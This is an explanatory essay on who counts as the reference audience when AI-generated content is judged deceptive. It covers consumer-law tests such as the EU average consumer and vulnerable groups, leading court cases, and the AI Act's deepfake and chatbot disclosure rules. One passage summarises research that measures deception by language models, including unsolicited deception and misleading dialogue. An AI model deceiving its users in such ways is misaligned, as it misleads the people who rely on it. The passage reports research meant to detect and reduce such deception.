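# Whose perception defines deception when AI-generated content is judged misleading

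## What is a reference audience, and why does a finding of deception need one?

A reference audience is the person or group whose perception decides whether content counts as deceptive. Regulators, courts and researchers all rely on one when they call something misleading, because misleading content must mislead somebody, but they often don't say who. This matters for synthetic media (images, audio, video or text generated or altered with AI) because some people recognise it at once and others think it is real.

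Suppose a toy shop advertises a robot dog with a realistic AI-generated video in which the dog trots up a staircase and comes back with a slipper. Most adults who see the advertisement can tell that AI made it, but many older viewers cannot, and children think it shows a real toy in a real house. If the typical adult decides, the video is probably not deceptive, at least about where the footage came from. If a typical seventy-five-year-old decides, it may well be deceptive, and if a six-year-old decides, it plainly is. Anyone who wants a single answer has to say first whose perception counts, because inspecting the video more closely will not settle that.

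In a similar case in Malaysia in 2025, an elderly couple travelled from Kuala Lumpur to a village in the state of Perak to ride a cable car that existed only in an AI-generated video, according to Asia News Network's *Elderly duo travel across Malaysia for cable car ride seen in clip*. The video, nearly three minutes long, showed a journalist from "TV Rakyat" introducing the attraction and interviewing visitors, people queuing at a ticket counter, and the car travelling over trees and past grazing deer. When the couple asked a hotel worker about the ride, she thought they were joking. The OECD's *Elderly Couple Misled by AI-Generated Video Travels for Non-Existent Cable Car Ride* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, classes the episode as actual harm, citing a six-hour journey, disappointment and embarrassment. The video clearly deceived the couple, but whether a regulator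 or researcher should classify it as deceptive depends on whether those two people can represent its audience.

### Deception by effect and deception by intent

"Deceive" has two common meanings. In the effect-based sense, content deceives when it causes a recipient to believe something false. In the intent-based sense, the sender must also have meant to cause that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* begins with an effect-based dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", and explains why many philosophers find it too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red under a certain light would deceive. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves Paul expecting one on C. S. Lewis. These philosophers keep "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead"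 for both intentional and unintentional ones.

The traditional intent-based definition of deception still requires a recipient, because "deceive" is a success verb and a lie that nobody believes is only an attempt. The recipient doesn't have to be the person the sender was addressing, since someone can deceive an eavesdropper. This matters for anything published online, where the people who see a video are often not the people its maker had in mind.

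Consumer law mostly judges a practice by its effect on consumers. The EU chapter *Unfair Commercial Practices* treats a practice as misleading if it "deceives or is likely to deceive" the average consumer, a notional buyer who is reasonably well-informed and observant, whatever the trader meant. In its policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) similarly considers whether a practice is likely to mislead, and does not require that it has misled anyone. Intent matters only as evidence. For instance, if a seller meant to convey a certain message, the FTC presumes that a consumer who understood it that way was reasonable.

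A finding of deception needs a reference audience largely because of the words "likely to". A regulator who acts on a likelihood, perhaps before any victim has come forward, can't rely on counting actual victims and has to imagine how a viewer would respond.

Under the EU's AI Act, too, a deepfake needs no intention to deceive, according to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the Act's transparency rules. The term roughly covers realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results, which a company might make without meaning to fool anybody. Academic definitions usually involve deceptive purposes. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 papers and found a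 stated or implied definition in 659. Deceptive purposes figured in 624 of those (94.7%) and non-deceptive purposes in 110, with some papers covering both. The reviewers used a language model to sort the papers, so the exact shares are imprecise, but the gap is wide. A researcher and a regulator can easily disagree about whether a particular video is a deepfake.

Researchers who test AI systems for deception divide along the same line. Some look only at the sender. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), for example, compares how strongly a language model reports believing an answer with how firmly the model commits to it. For two models, the paper reports that commitment exceeded belief in every group of answers flagged as deceptive and in none of the unflagged groups. Such a test has no audience, which would be an advantage if a model's beliefs were easy to establish, but they are not. *Difficulties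 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model appears to believe shifts with the context far more than the beliefs of a person or an animal do, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Intent is even harder to establish. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran guessing-game and stock-trading experiments on two families of models and found that behaviour that looks deceptive could arise without the mechanism observers might assume. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive output, but Shkolnikov argues that even this does not establish that the model is an agent in the deception.

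Partly for such reasons, other researchers leave intent out. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, borrow a functional definition from the study of animal behaviour. They call an output deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and if "a credulous, rational recipient" acting on it would help the model carry out its instructions. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure how far a listener's beliefs are from the facts. Their formal model assumes a naive listener, who takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. Neither group has to infer a model's intent, but both have to specify a recipient, and both choose a very trusting one.

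### Authenticity, truthfulness and materiality

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish authenticity, which is whether content really has the source or origin it appears to have, from truthfulness, which is whether what the content shows or says about the world is correct. A viewer of the robot-dog video can easily be mistaken about one and not the other. A viewer who thinks that a camera filmed the toy is wrong about authenticity. If the actual toy can only roll across a flat floor, a viewer who expects it to climb stairs is wrong about truthfulness. Even the adults who spotted the AI can make this second mistake, because they may assume that the shop animated something the toy can do. If the toy does climb stairs, a grandmother who took the video for real footage is right about what the toy can do, but wrong about how the video was made.

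That one false belief matters if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what a person decides or does. The FTC considers a misrepresentation material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The EU test is whether the practice is likely to cause the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. If the grandmother wanted a toy that climbs stairs and got one, her mistake about the camera probably changed nothing. In other cases, people act on the content's origin. The Malaysian couple had watched what appeared to be a television reporter interviewing satisfied visitors, and it is hard to believe that they would have set out if they had known that neither the reporter nor the visitors existed.

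A label that discloses the use of AI can correct a false belief about whether a video is authentic, but not about whether its claims are true. The shop could print "made with AI" across the video and still leave buyers believing that the dog can climb stairs. The European Commission warns that labelling a deepfake does not make misleading advertising lawful, and that a label should have no influence on whether the content is illegal under other rules.

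Synthetic content can also inform viewers accurately without a label. One of the Commission's examples is a science programme whose presenter walks through mountains while an AI-manipulated background animation shows how far the glaciers have retreated. The Commission does not class this as a deepfake, so the labelling duty for deepfakes does not apply.

Accurate content can also mislead. EU legislators count a practice as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive, "even if the information is factually correct". Philosophers call this "paltering" when it is deliberate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." in the hope of passing for a physician. In the toy shop example, suppose that the dog can climb carpeted stairs but slips on bare wood, and that the video shows a carpeted staircase without comment.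 Nothing in the video is false, but it could still mislead buyers, depending on what they infer from it. The answer therefore depends again on which buyers are considered.

### Which people, how attentive, and how many

Anyone who tests for deception chooses, knowingly or not, whose perception counts, how much attention and knowledge to assume those people have, and how many of them the content must fool.

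Whether content is found deceptive can depend on whose perception is measured. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants aged 65 and over frequently mistook AI-written advertisements for human work, while those aged 18 to 24 identified the AI with 73% accuracy. The older participants also placed the highest value on "genuine" and "natural" qualities, whereas the younger ones cared more about whether they liked the result. In this sample, then, the ads' origin mattered most to the people who most often got it wrong. A change of audience can therefore alter materiality as well as the rate of error.

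The same person's attention and knowledge can vary. A viewer who has been warned to look for AI will watch the robot dog differently than when scrolling on a phone while cooking. The FTC allows for this by noting that reasonable consumers may glance only at a headline, so accurate text further down may not correct a false one. Knowledge can also expose a fake without close attention. The hotel worker in Perak did not have to study the video for flaws, because she would almost certainly have known if there were a cable car nearby. Knowledge of a genre also shapes what viewers believe. The European Commission observes that a cinema audience does not expect a film's special effects to be authentic.

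The FTC's threshold for how many people must be misled is "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, though an evaluator could set a stricter or laxer one. Before applying any threshold, the evaluator has to decide who counts as fooled. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), participants watched one version of a video and said whether somebody had digitally altered it. When both the pictures and the narration were synthetic, 54% answered yes, 18% answered no and 28% did not know. The video fooled 18% of these viewers if only a wrong answer counts, and 46% if not knowing counts too. A "yes" does not always reflect recognition either, because 14% of those who saw the unaltered version also answered yes.

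These choices also interact. If children are a small part of the robot-dog video's audience, the video could fool nearly every child but only a modest share of all viewers. An evaluator who reports only the overall share has in effect decided not to count children separately. A threshold therefore means little unless readers know which viewers were counted.

### The viewer people ought to be and the viewers they are

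These choices reflect a difference between normative and empirical viewers. A normative viewer is a standard, someone who looks at content as carefully as people ought to, while an empirical viewer represents how people have been found to look at it. The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) uses a normative viewer, the average consumer. It states that the average consumer test "is not a statistical test" and leaves national courts and authorities to judge the typical reaction for themselves.

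Evidence about empirical viewers has to come from experiments such as *Synthetic Realities* (2026), in which 87 people judged whether 36 video clips, half of them real, were real or AI-generated. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a written description. They also misjudged about a third of the real footage. Each method of generation was represented by six clips, so the percentages could shift a good deal with other clips. Still, these viewers knew that they were looking for AI, and they did worse than chance on the text-generated clips. A court that expected its notional viewer to spot such clips would be assuming an ability that these attentive participants lacked.

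There are still reasons to keep a normative viewer. Publishers cannot foresee every misreading, and the FTC does not hold a company liable for each one. A survey can show that an advertisement misled 30% of a sample, but not whether 30% is too many or whether the researchers sampled the right people. The drawback is that content can pass even when it deceives real viewers who are less careful than the normative one.

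In practice, a normative standard and evidence of actual beliefs are often used together. The FTC defines its viewer by a norm, the consumer acting reasonably, and sometimes asks for evidence of what such consumers believe. In a 1976 case about authenticity, its staff alleged that a seller of unmarked craft goods in Alaska had led buyers to think that Alaska Natives had made them there by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because the staff had not shown that buyers assumed this, and the commissioners were unwilling to infer it from the goods themselves.

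## Who is the average consumer in European law, and when does a vulnerable group take that place?

The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, developed the concept of the average consumer in disputes over packaging and advertising, and legislators wrote it into the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in 2005. In some cases, the average member of a narrower group, such as children, replaces the average consumer.

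Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, trace the idea of the average consumer to *Cassis de Dijon*, a 1979 case in which the Court preferred informing consumers to prohibiting commercial practices. A country that bans a misleading label also shuts out foreign goods that carry it, so a country that could ban any label liable to confuse its least attentive shoppers could block a great deal of trade. Emiliou (2024), in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, writes that the average consumer originated in cases where the judges had to weigh the risk of misleading people against the free movement of goods. (An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a ruling before the judges decide.) This origin in trade cases helps explain why the average consumer is assumed to be fairly careful.

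### The six-grain eggs

The Court of Justice gave the best-known statement of the test in *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky* (1998). A German company sold eggs as "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs". According to the company, the six cereals made up 60% of the hens' feed. It also put a slip in each box praising the feed's effect on the eggs. In 1989 the food inspectors of the Steinfurt district told the company to remove both the description and the slip, and the company's director, Rudolf Tusky, was fined the next year.

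Two German courts sided with the inspectors. The appeal judges thought the box was likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers, who would suppose that the hens ate only the six cereals and that the eggs had special characteristics. The company replied that the judges had no expert opinion to prove that anybody was misled.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice how judges should decide whether consumers are misled. It asked whether they should find out what consumers actually expect, if necessary by surveying a representative sample, or use an "objectified" purchaser, whom judges construct by legal interpretation regardless of what real shoppers think. If real expectations mattered, the German court also wanted to know whether to consult the informed average consumer or the casual one, and whether judges could set a percentage of consumers who must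 share an expectation for it to count.

The Court of Justice judges whether a statement is misleading by what it would lead a hypothetical average consumer to expect. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The Court noted that it had applied this standard in earlier cases without commissioning a poll or an expert's report, and said that national courts should generally be able to do the same. A national court that has "particular difficulty" may still order a survey or an expert's report, under its own national law, "as guidance for its judgment". The national court also decides what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban, because European law did not fix one. The Court of Justice's *Case C-220/98*, about a product name that might suggest qualities the product lacked, also allows national courts to commission a survey.

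Earlier European law came closer to counting the people affected. Under a 1984 directive, advertising was misleading if it was likely to deceive the persons "to whom it is addressed or whom it reaches". In a 1992 case about imported cars advertised as new despite already being registered, the Court told the national judges to consider whether the registration would have put off a significant number of buyers.

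The two parts of the egg ruling are in tension. If judges construct the average consumer, a poll of real shoppers can't measure that person directly, because some respondents will be less careful than the construct and others more careful. Even if a poll found that many shoppers misread the egg box, a judge would still have to decide whether a reasonably careful shopper would have misread it. The Court of Justice did not decide that question for the eggs and sent the case back to Germany.

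### What "not a statistical test" means

Seven years later, the European Union adopted the Court's formula in the directive's recital 18, one of the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles. The legislators added that judges should consider "social, cultural and linguistic factors", so the average consumer can react differently in Finland than in Portugal.

Under the same recital, the test is not statistical, so "average" does not refer to an arithmetic mean or a majority. A judge does not have to find out what most people believe. The judge could therefore find an advertisement lawful even though it misled many people, if he or she thought they had been careless, or find one unlawful without knowing how many people it misled. Judges can still use statistical evidence such as a survey for guidance, as the Court allowed in the egg case.

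It is less clear how careless a consumer can be and still get protection. Emiliou quotes the European Commission's guidance on the directive, which excludes the "very credulous, naive or cursory consumer" because protecting that person would be disproportionate and would create an unjustified barrier to trade. Emiliou calls this "quite a low minimum threshold", but the word "cursory" could exclude many people who watch online video. Someone who half-watches the toy shop's robot dog while cooking is paying cursory attention, but that is also how people typically watch short videos. Whether the law protects that viewer would depend on which of these points the judge stresses.

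The standard has spread beyond the directive, and the EU's AI Act borrows its wording. In the United Kingdom, a new statute has governed unfair commercial practices since 6 April 2025. According to the British government's guidance, also titled *Unfair Commercial Practices*, the statute keeps much of the scope and effect of the earlier regulations.

### When a group takes the average consumer's place

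Under Article 5 of *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a court ordinarily asks how the average consumer whom a practice reaches or is addressed to would react. If the trader directs the practice at a particular group, the court instead asks how the average member of that group would react.

Such a group does not have to be weak. If the toy shop advertised its robot dog only to subscribers of a robotics magazine, the benchmark would be an average subscriber, who would probably be harder to fool than the general public. If the shop ran the same video between cartoons, the benchmark would probably be an average child in that audience.

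Article 5(3) protects vulnerable people even when the trader has not singled them out. Suppose the shop shows its video to everyone. Most people recognise the AI, but older viewers buy the dog because they think the footage is real. A court that considered only the average consumer might find nothing wrong. Under Article 5(3), it can judge the video from the perspective of the average older viewer if the case meets several conditions.

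The people affected must form "a clearly identifiable group". People over seventy-five would probably qualify, and so would people with a particular disability. People who happened to be tired at the time seem much less likely to qualify, although tiredness may have made them just as easy to mislead.

The group must also be particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". It can be vulnerable to the practice or to the underlying product. An older viewer who can't tell AI footage from a recording is vulnerable to the practice. A seriously ill person may be vulnerable to a product such as a supposed cure, even if the seller describes it in restrained terms. The article simply lists these causes of vulnerability, but recital 19 introduces them with "such as", which suggests they are examples. Lawyers can therefore argue about whether loneliness or debt would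 count.

The practice must also be likely to distort the economic behaviour "only" of that group. The distortion must be material, which here also means that the practice appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. The word "only" makes sense because the ordinary test already covers a practice that also distorts the average consumer's behaviour. But it causes a problem when a video misleads most older viewers and a few younger ones. Read literally, "only" would let the shop escape liability by pointing to the younger victims. A court would do better to ask whether the video also misled the average consumer.

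The effect must also be one the trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee", so a shop can't defend itself by saying that it never thought about older customers. If grandparents had been asking under the video which house it was filmed in, the shop would have trouble arguing that it couldn't have foreseen their mistake. Published experiments in which older people often took AI-written advertisements for human work would make that argument even harder.

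Even then, the benchmark is the group's average member, not its most trusting one. The provision also does not affect the common advertising practice of making exaggerated claims or claims not meant literally. If the video showed the robot dog flying to the moon, the shop could rely on this, although some six-year-olds might believe the video. Ondrejová, a Czech legal scholar, calls Article 5(3) "an important corrective mechanism" in a directive whose main standard is the average consumer.

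An annex to the directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is an advertisement that directly urges children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it. If the robot-dog video ended with "Tell Grandma you want one!", the shop would probably have broken the law, whatever any child or grandmother believed about the footage.

### Raspberry tea without raspberries

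The Court of Justice's decision in *Teekanne* (2015) depended on how much small print the average consumer reads. A German federation of consumer organisations had objected to a fruit tea called "Felix raspberry and vanilla adventure". Its carton had pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers and a seal reading "only natural ingredients", but the tea contained nothing derived from raspberries or vanilla. The list of ingredients on one side of the carton was accurate and included "natural flavouring with a taste of vanilla".

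An appeal court in Düsseldorf thought that the list settled the matter, since the average consumer could learn from it that the flavourings merely tasted of raspberry and vanilla. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed. It thought that the pictures on the carton could give even a reasonably careful shopper a false impression and discourage the shopper from reading the list, which was in much smaller print.

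The Court of Justice repeated its earlier view that consumers who care about a product's composition will read the ingredients first. But it ruled that a label can still mislead even if its ingredient list is correct. A producer may not use names or pictures to suggest that an ingredient is present when only the ingredient list shows that it is not.

The case fell under food-labelling law rather than the 2005 directive, but the court used the same average consumer. Hinrichs and De Hert see the case as a move away from a strict reading of that standard, towards a more realistic analysis of how people respond to what traders show them. It also shows how much the test depends on a judge's view of how ordinary people behave. The two German courts applied the same test to the same carton, and each inferred from the packaging what a shopper would think, but they reached opposite conclusions.

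Someone could make a similar argument about a faint "made with AI" line beneath the robot-dog video. The line would be accurate, and an observant viewer could find it. But if the images strongly suggest a real toy in a real house, a court following *Teekanne* could hold that the line did not correct that impression.

### Compass Banca and the limits of rationality

An Italian court later asked the Court of Justice how rational the average consumer is. Between 2015 and 2018 the lender Compass Banca had offered its borrowers insurance against events unrelated to their loans. Borrowers could have the loan without the insurance, but they signed both contracts at the same time, and the Italian competition authority found that consumers widely saw the two as inseparable. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the signatures. The company refused, but offered to contact customers after seven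 days to ask whether they still wanted the insurance, and to pay the premium for that week. In 2019 the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive commercial practice.

On appeal, the Italian Council of State asked whether judges should define the average consumer according to "the best science and experience". It contrasted *homo economicus*, a perfectly rational actor who gathers the relevant information and understands the consequences of each choice, with the theory of bounded rationality. Under that theory, people can take in only so much complex information and often decide without all of it. The difference matters because a perfectly rational borrower would learn that the insurance was optional, however the lender presented it. A borrower with bounded rationality might be swayed by the framing, or how the lender presented the choice, and conclude from two contracts lying side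 by side that both needed signing.

Emiliou advised the Court that "reasonably" well-informed does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly" well-informed. In Emiliou's view, the average consumer may act rationally in some situations but irrationally in others, such as when buying compulsively or under emotional stress. Emiliou added that legislators would have had no reason to adopt the directive if consumers always acted rationally.

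In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice kept the old definition but accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair a person's decisions. In that definition, "reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not the details of the particular transaction, which the trader has to supply. "Reasonably observant and circumspect" allows for the influence of a bias, provided that the bias is likely to affect such a person enough to materially change their behaviour.

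The mere risk of a bias is therefore not enough. Under the English text quoted in *Who is the average consumer* (2024), on the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, a court may find a practice unfair on this ground only if it is "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour. Both the blog's commentator and Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high bar. The Court held that the lender's practice of offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive. It could still be misleading, which was for the Italian courts to decide.

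The judges also excluded consumers who are more or less careful than the average one. The benchmark is objective, so what a particular person knows does not matter. Neither the hotel worker in Perak, who must have known that there was no cable car nearby, nor someone who believes every video would be the benchmark. A practice also falls outside the prohibition if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, found this English wording reassuring.

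This last exclusion seems to conflict with Article 5(3), which names credulity as a cause of vulnerability, unless the exclusion covers only isolated gullible individuals. On that reading, credulous people could be protected when they form a clearly identifiable group and the trader could foresee the effect on them. This will seldom be easy to show, because credulity, unlike age, is not usually visible to a trader. A plausible exception would be a seller who bought a list of people who had already answered fraudulent letters.

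Under *Compass Banca*, a court judging AI-generated advertising may have to decide whether every consumer can now be presumed to know that a shop can generate a realistic video of a toy on a staircase. The Court described the concept of the average consumer as not static, so the answer can change as that knowledge spreads. But consumers who know that such videos exist may still not recognise one. The participants in *Synthetic Realities* had been told to expect AI clips and still took many of them for real footage.

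A consumer group might also argue that people are biased towards trusting whatever looks like camera footage. It would have to show that the bias affects a reasonably careful viewer of this particular video and changes what that viewer does. The obvious way to test this would be an experiment that shows similar groups of buyers either the AI video or real footage of the same toy, and compares how many want to buy it. But neither the egg ruling nor *Compass Banca* requires an experiment, and a judge could still decide from the video alone.

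Commentators disagree about how far such evidence should go. The *Recent developments in European Consumer Law* post argues that judges should not reduce the test to an approximation of real behaviour, even with the help of behavioural science or AI, because they are deciding how much protection consumers ought to have. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, welcomes the Court's attention to biases but criticises it for not explaining what else counts as a "constraint". That omission matters in practice because a borrower's urgent need for money can make them sign too quickly, even though it is not a cognitive bias.

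### Is everyone vulnerable online?

Many scholars think that the average consumer was never realistic and has become less so online. Hinrichs and De Hert cite Natali Helberger and colleagues' work on "digital vulnerability", which raises the concern that firms can now use data to identify and exploit individual people's biases. Some scholars conclude that the law should treat vulnerability as a universal condition rather than the exceptional status of a few groups, because firms design online services to infer people's weaknesses, amplify them, and even create new ones. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) describes several ways in which personalised marketing can exploit vulnerabilities, both internal and external to the person.

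The directive fits this kind of selling badly. A usually careful person may be easy to mislead at midnight after losing a job, without belonging to "a clearly identifiable group". Personalisation also splits up the audience. If the toy shop used AI to generate a different robot-dog video for each customer, showing an old man his late spaniel and a child a classmate's toy, no two people would see the same advertisement. A court could still ask how an average consumer would react to each video, but the shop would have designed it for a particular person. BEUC, the umbrella organisation of European consumer groups, commissioned research on such problems. Its *EU consumer protection* (2021) examines the shortcomings of the categories of average, vulnerable and targeted consumers in light of profiling.

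Profiling could make foreseeability easier to prove, because a trader who has collected data about a customer's grief or debts can hardly claim that the effect of exploiting them was unforeseeable. This helps only if the customer also belongs to a group that Article 5(3) protects.

The main reply to these critics is that traders and courts need a benchmark they can know in advance. A shop deciding whether to publish an advertisement can consider how a reasonably careful person would understand it, but can't anticipate every viewer's state of mind. The European Union justified the directive partly on this ground, saying that consumers and businesses could rely on "clearly defined legal concepts" across all member states. If everybody counted as vulnerable, courts would also need a new way to distinguish an unfair advertisement from one that a few people misunderstood.

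This reply has some force, but the benchmark's wording is more predictable than its results. In the raspberry tea case, two German courts agreed on the wording of the test but disagreed on the outcome. Hinrichs and De Hert expect more such disagreement after *Compass Banca*, because national courts have broad discretion and little guidance on when a bias has been "duly established". A universal presumption of vulnerability would probably make results even less predictable. A narrower reform might help, such as a rule that makes a trader who uses a known weakness to target people responsible for the effect on people with that weakness. Traders would then know in advance which audience counts, and they would already have the data needed to apply the rule.

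New legislation could settle some of this. The European Commission has included the directive in a review of whether EU consumer law ensures fairness online, and a Digital Fairness Act, still only planned in December 2025, would address consumers' specific vulnerabilities there. Writing that month, Hinrichs and De Hert doubted that the Commission would adopt a more protective idea of the consumer, given the recent turn towards deregulation in EU digital law. They thought the average consumer, slightly updated, might be "here to stay".

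## Whose perception counts under the EU AI Act?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, applies a standard like that of the average consumer to chatbots but not to deepfakes. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably careful person. A company that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. Whether a video is a deepfake depends on how it would appear to the people the company can expect it to reach, and the company can't assume that all of them are reasonably careful.

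The Act only outlines these tests, and the details are in guidelines set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) lists the guidelines as appearing in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, such guidelines carry considerable practical weight, according to *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), a commentary on an earlier draft by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

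The duty to disclose a chatbot falls on its provider, the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duty to label a deepfake falls on its deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI professionally to make it. Under the Act, someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it, even if many people believe it. If a toy shop orders an advertisement from an agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency would have to label any deepfake in it, not the shop.

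### When is it obvious that a chatbot is an AI?

Under Article 50(1), a provider can leave out the notice to users if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context. This wording is almost the same as in the six-grain egg case, and the European Commission wants providers to interpret it consistently with consumer law. The provider has to demonstrate that the exception applies.

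In the July text, the provider works out who this person is in two steps. It first identifies the audience that the system is intended and reasonably likely to interact with. That audience can be wider than the provider had in mind, because anyone may use a chatbot on a public website or encounter a robot in a shopping centre. The provider then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of the audience is. It must expect less if the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, and it can expect more if only professionals can use the system. It should also consider how well the audience understands digital technology and AI, along with social, cultural and linguistic factors.

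The exception applies only if the AI would be obvious to that person. Visible mechanical parts make a robot easier to recognise, while a natural-sounding voice or a human profile picture makes a chatbot harder to recognise. The Commission wants the exception read narrowly because it deprives people of information. It also observes that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with a human. It therefore limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" for an average person in the audience.

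A provider can't avoid this by arguing that everybody has heard of chatbots. In the Commission's view, people who know that AI systems exist do not necessarily recognise one when they encounter it.

The Commission's examples of obvious AI mostly involve trained users or narrow functions. They include code assistants available only to professional developers, diagnostic tools for trained health workers, and AI built into a home appliance that only helps to operate it. Helpdesk chatbots whose replies people may mistake for human ones do not count as obvious, and neither does a robotic companion pet that closely resembles a real animal and imitates how pets behave with people. A robot dog that has convincing fur and responds to stroking could therefore need its own notice, separate from any advertisement for it.

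The exception for obvious AI narrowed during drafting, as its treatment of video games shows. The draft gave AI-controlled video game characters as an example of obvious AI. Germany's bar association, the Deutscher Anwaltverein, pointed out in its *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission in Bezug auf einen Entwurf für Leitlinien* (2026) that some games take place in virtual reality, where such characters can be realistic human avatars. The draft also listed realistic avatars in virtual reality among the cases where users need a notice. In the July text, the exception covers only single-player games in which it is clear that no other person can take part, and only if the AI is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones.

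### What counts as a deepfake?

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission divides this definition into four conditions, all of which must hold.

The content must closely resemble its subject, but the resemblance need not be perfect. The deployer judges this by objectively comparing the two to see whether the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features.

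The subject must also be "existing", which the Commission interprets broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented grandmother praising the robot dog could count, and so could a cable car that nobody ever built. The condition excludes things that defy nature and "have no potential to mislead", such as dragons or elephants driving cars.

The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. This excludes very little, because objects include consumer goods and buildings, entities include animals, and events include almost any realistic scene.

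Finally, the content must falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. This condition most clearly requires a viewer, but the exclusion of unrealistic subjects also involves one, since somebody has to judge what could mislead. One of the Commission's examples is a cheese advertisement in which AI-generated mice argue in human language. The Commission does not class this as a deepfake, although some small children who see it may believe that mice talk. It does not explain why such a belief wouldn't matter. The most likely reason is that a rule covering every fantasy a child might believe would require labels on most cartoons.

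To decide whether content falsely appears authentic, the deployer has to consider it as a whole, including its message, where it will appear, who will see it and what those people expect. Inauthentic content may not be a deepfake if the audience does not expect authenticity in that setting. The Commission applies this test to parts of a work rather than to whole genres. An AI-generated background in a feature film is unlikely to mislead the audience, which seems to expect artificial scenery. A fully AI-generated actor, or a real one whom AI has made look younger, probably would mislead the audience, because it seems to expect a real performance.

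### The foreseeable audience

The European Commission says that a deployer should base this assessment on the audience it can reasonably foresee, which may be diverse, rather than on a hypothetical average person. This applies especially if the content may reach children, elderly people or others who know less about AI. If the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to them, this "may suffice" to make it a deepfake.

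The Act's wording supports this contrast. Article 50(1) describes a person with particular qualities, whereas the definition of a deepfake refers only to "a person". Suppose 90 of every 100 viewers of the robot-dog video are adults who recognise the AI, and the other ten are small children who don't. The average viewer is not fooled, but the ten children may be enough to make the video a deepfake.

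Greenberg Traurig noticed the same departure from consumer law in the draft and warned companies not to rely solely on the media literacy of their main audience. However, under the July text, deployers need to consider only the audience they could reasonably foresee, given the channels they intended to use. They need not consider people outside that audience who see the content because third parties shared it. If the shop puts its video in a newsletter for toy retailers and one of them reposts it publicly, the grandparents who then see it may be just as deceived as if the shop had shown it to them, but the shop had to consider them only if it could have foreseen the repost.

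A company that reads only the European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, could easily overlook some of the people whose expectations count. The page lists the composition of the foreseeable audience among the factors to consider, but then states that content may not be a deepfake if the "intended audience" does not expect authenticity. It does not mention that part of the audience can be enough. The guidelines also count the expectations of the foreseeable audience. A special-effects studio that posts a realistic clip for fellow professionals on a public page should therefore also consider what ordinary visitors will expect.

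### Deepfakes and misleading advertising

The European Commission states in footnote 32 of the guidelines that false appearance in the deepfake test "must be understood independently and distinctly" from the concept of deception in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

Under the directive, a vulnerable group replaces the average consumer only if, among other conditions, the practice is likely to distort the behaviour of that group alone. The deepfake test has no such condition and does not require that anyone be likely to buy anything. A grandmother's mistaken belief that a camera filmed the robot dog could therefore count towards making the video a deepfake, even if she would have bought the toy anyway.

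Misleading practices and deepfakes carry different remedies, which is some reason to judge them by different viewers' perceptions. A misleading practice is unlawful, so a court that protected the most credulous consumer could deprive everyone else of useful advertising. A deepfake can stay in circulation with a label, which burdens its publisher much less than a ban would. The main drawback of labelling is that people may stop noticing labels if they see too many. The Commission warns of this "banner blindness" when it discusses notices for chatbots.

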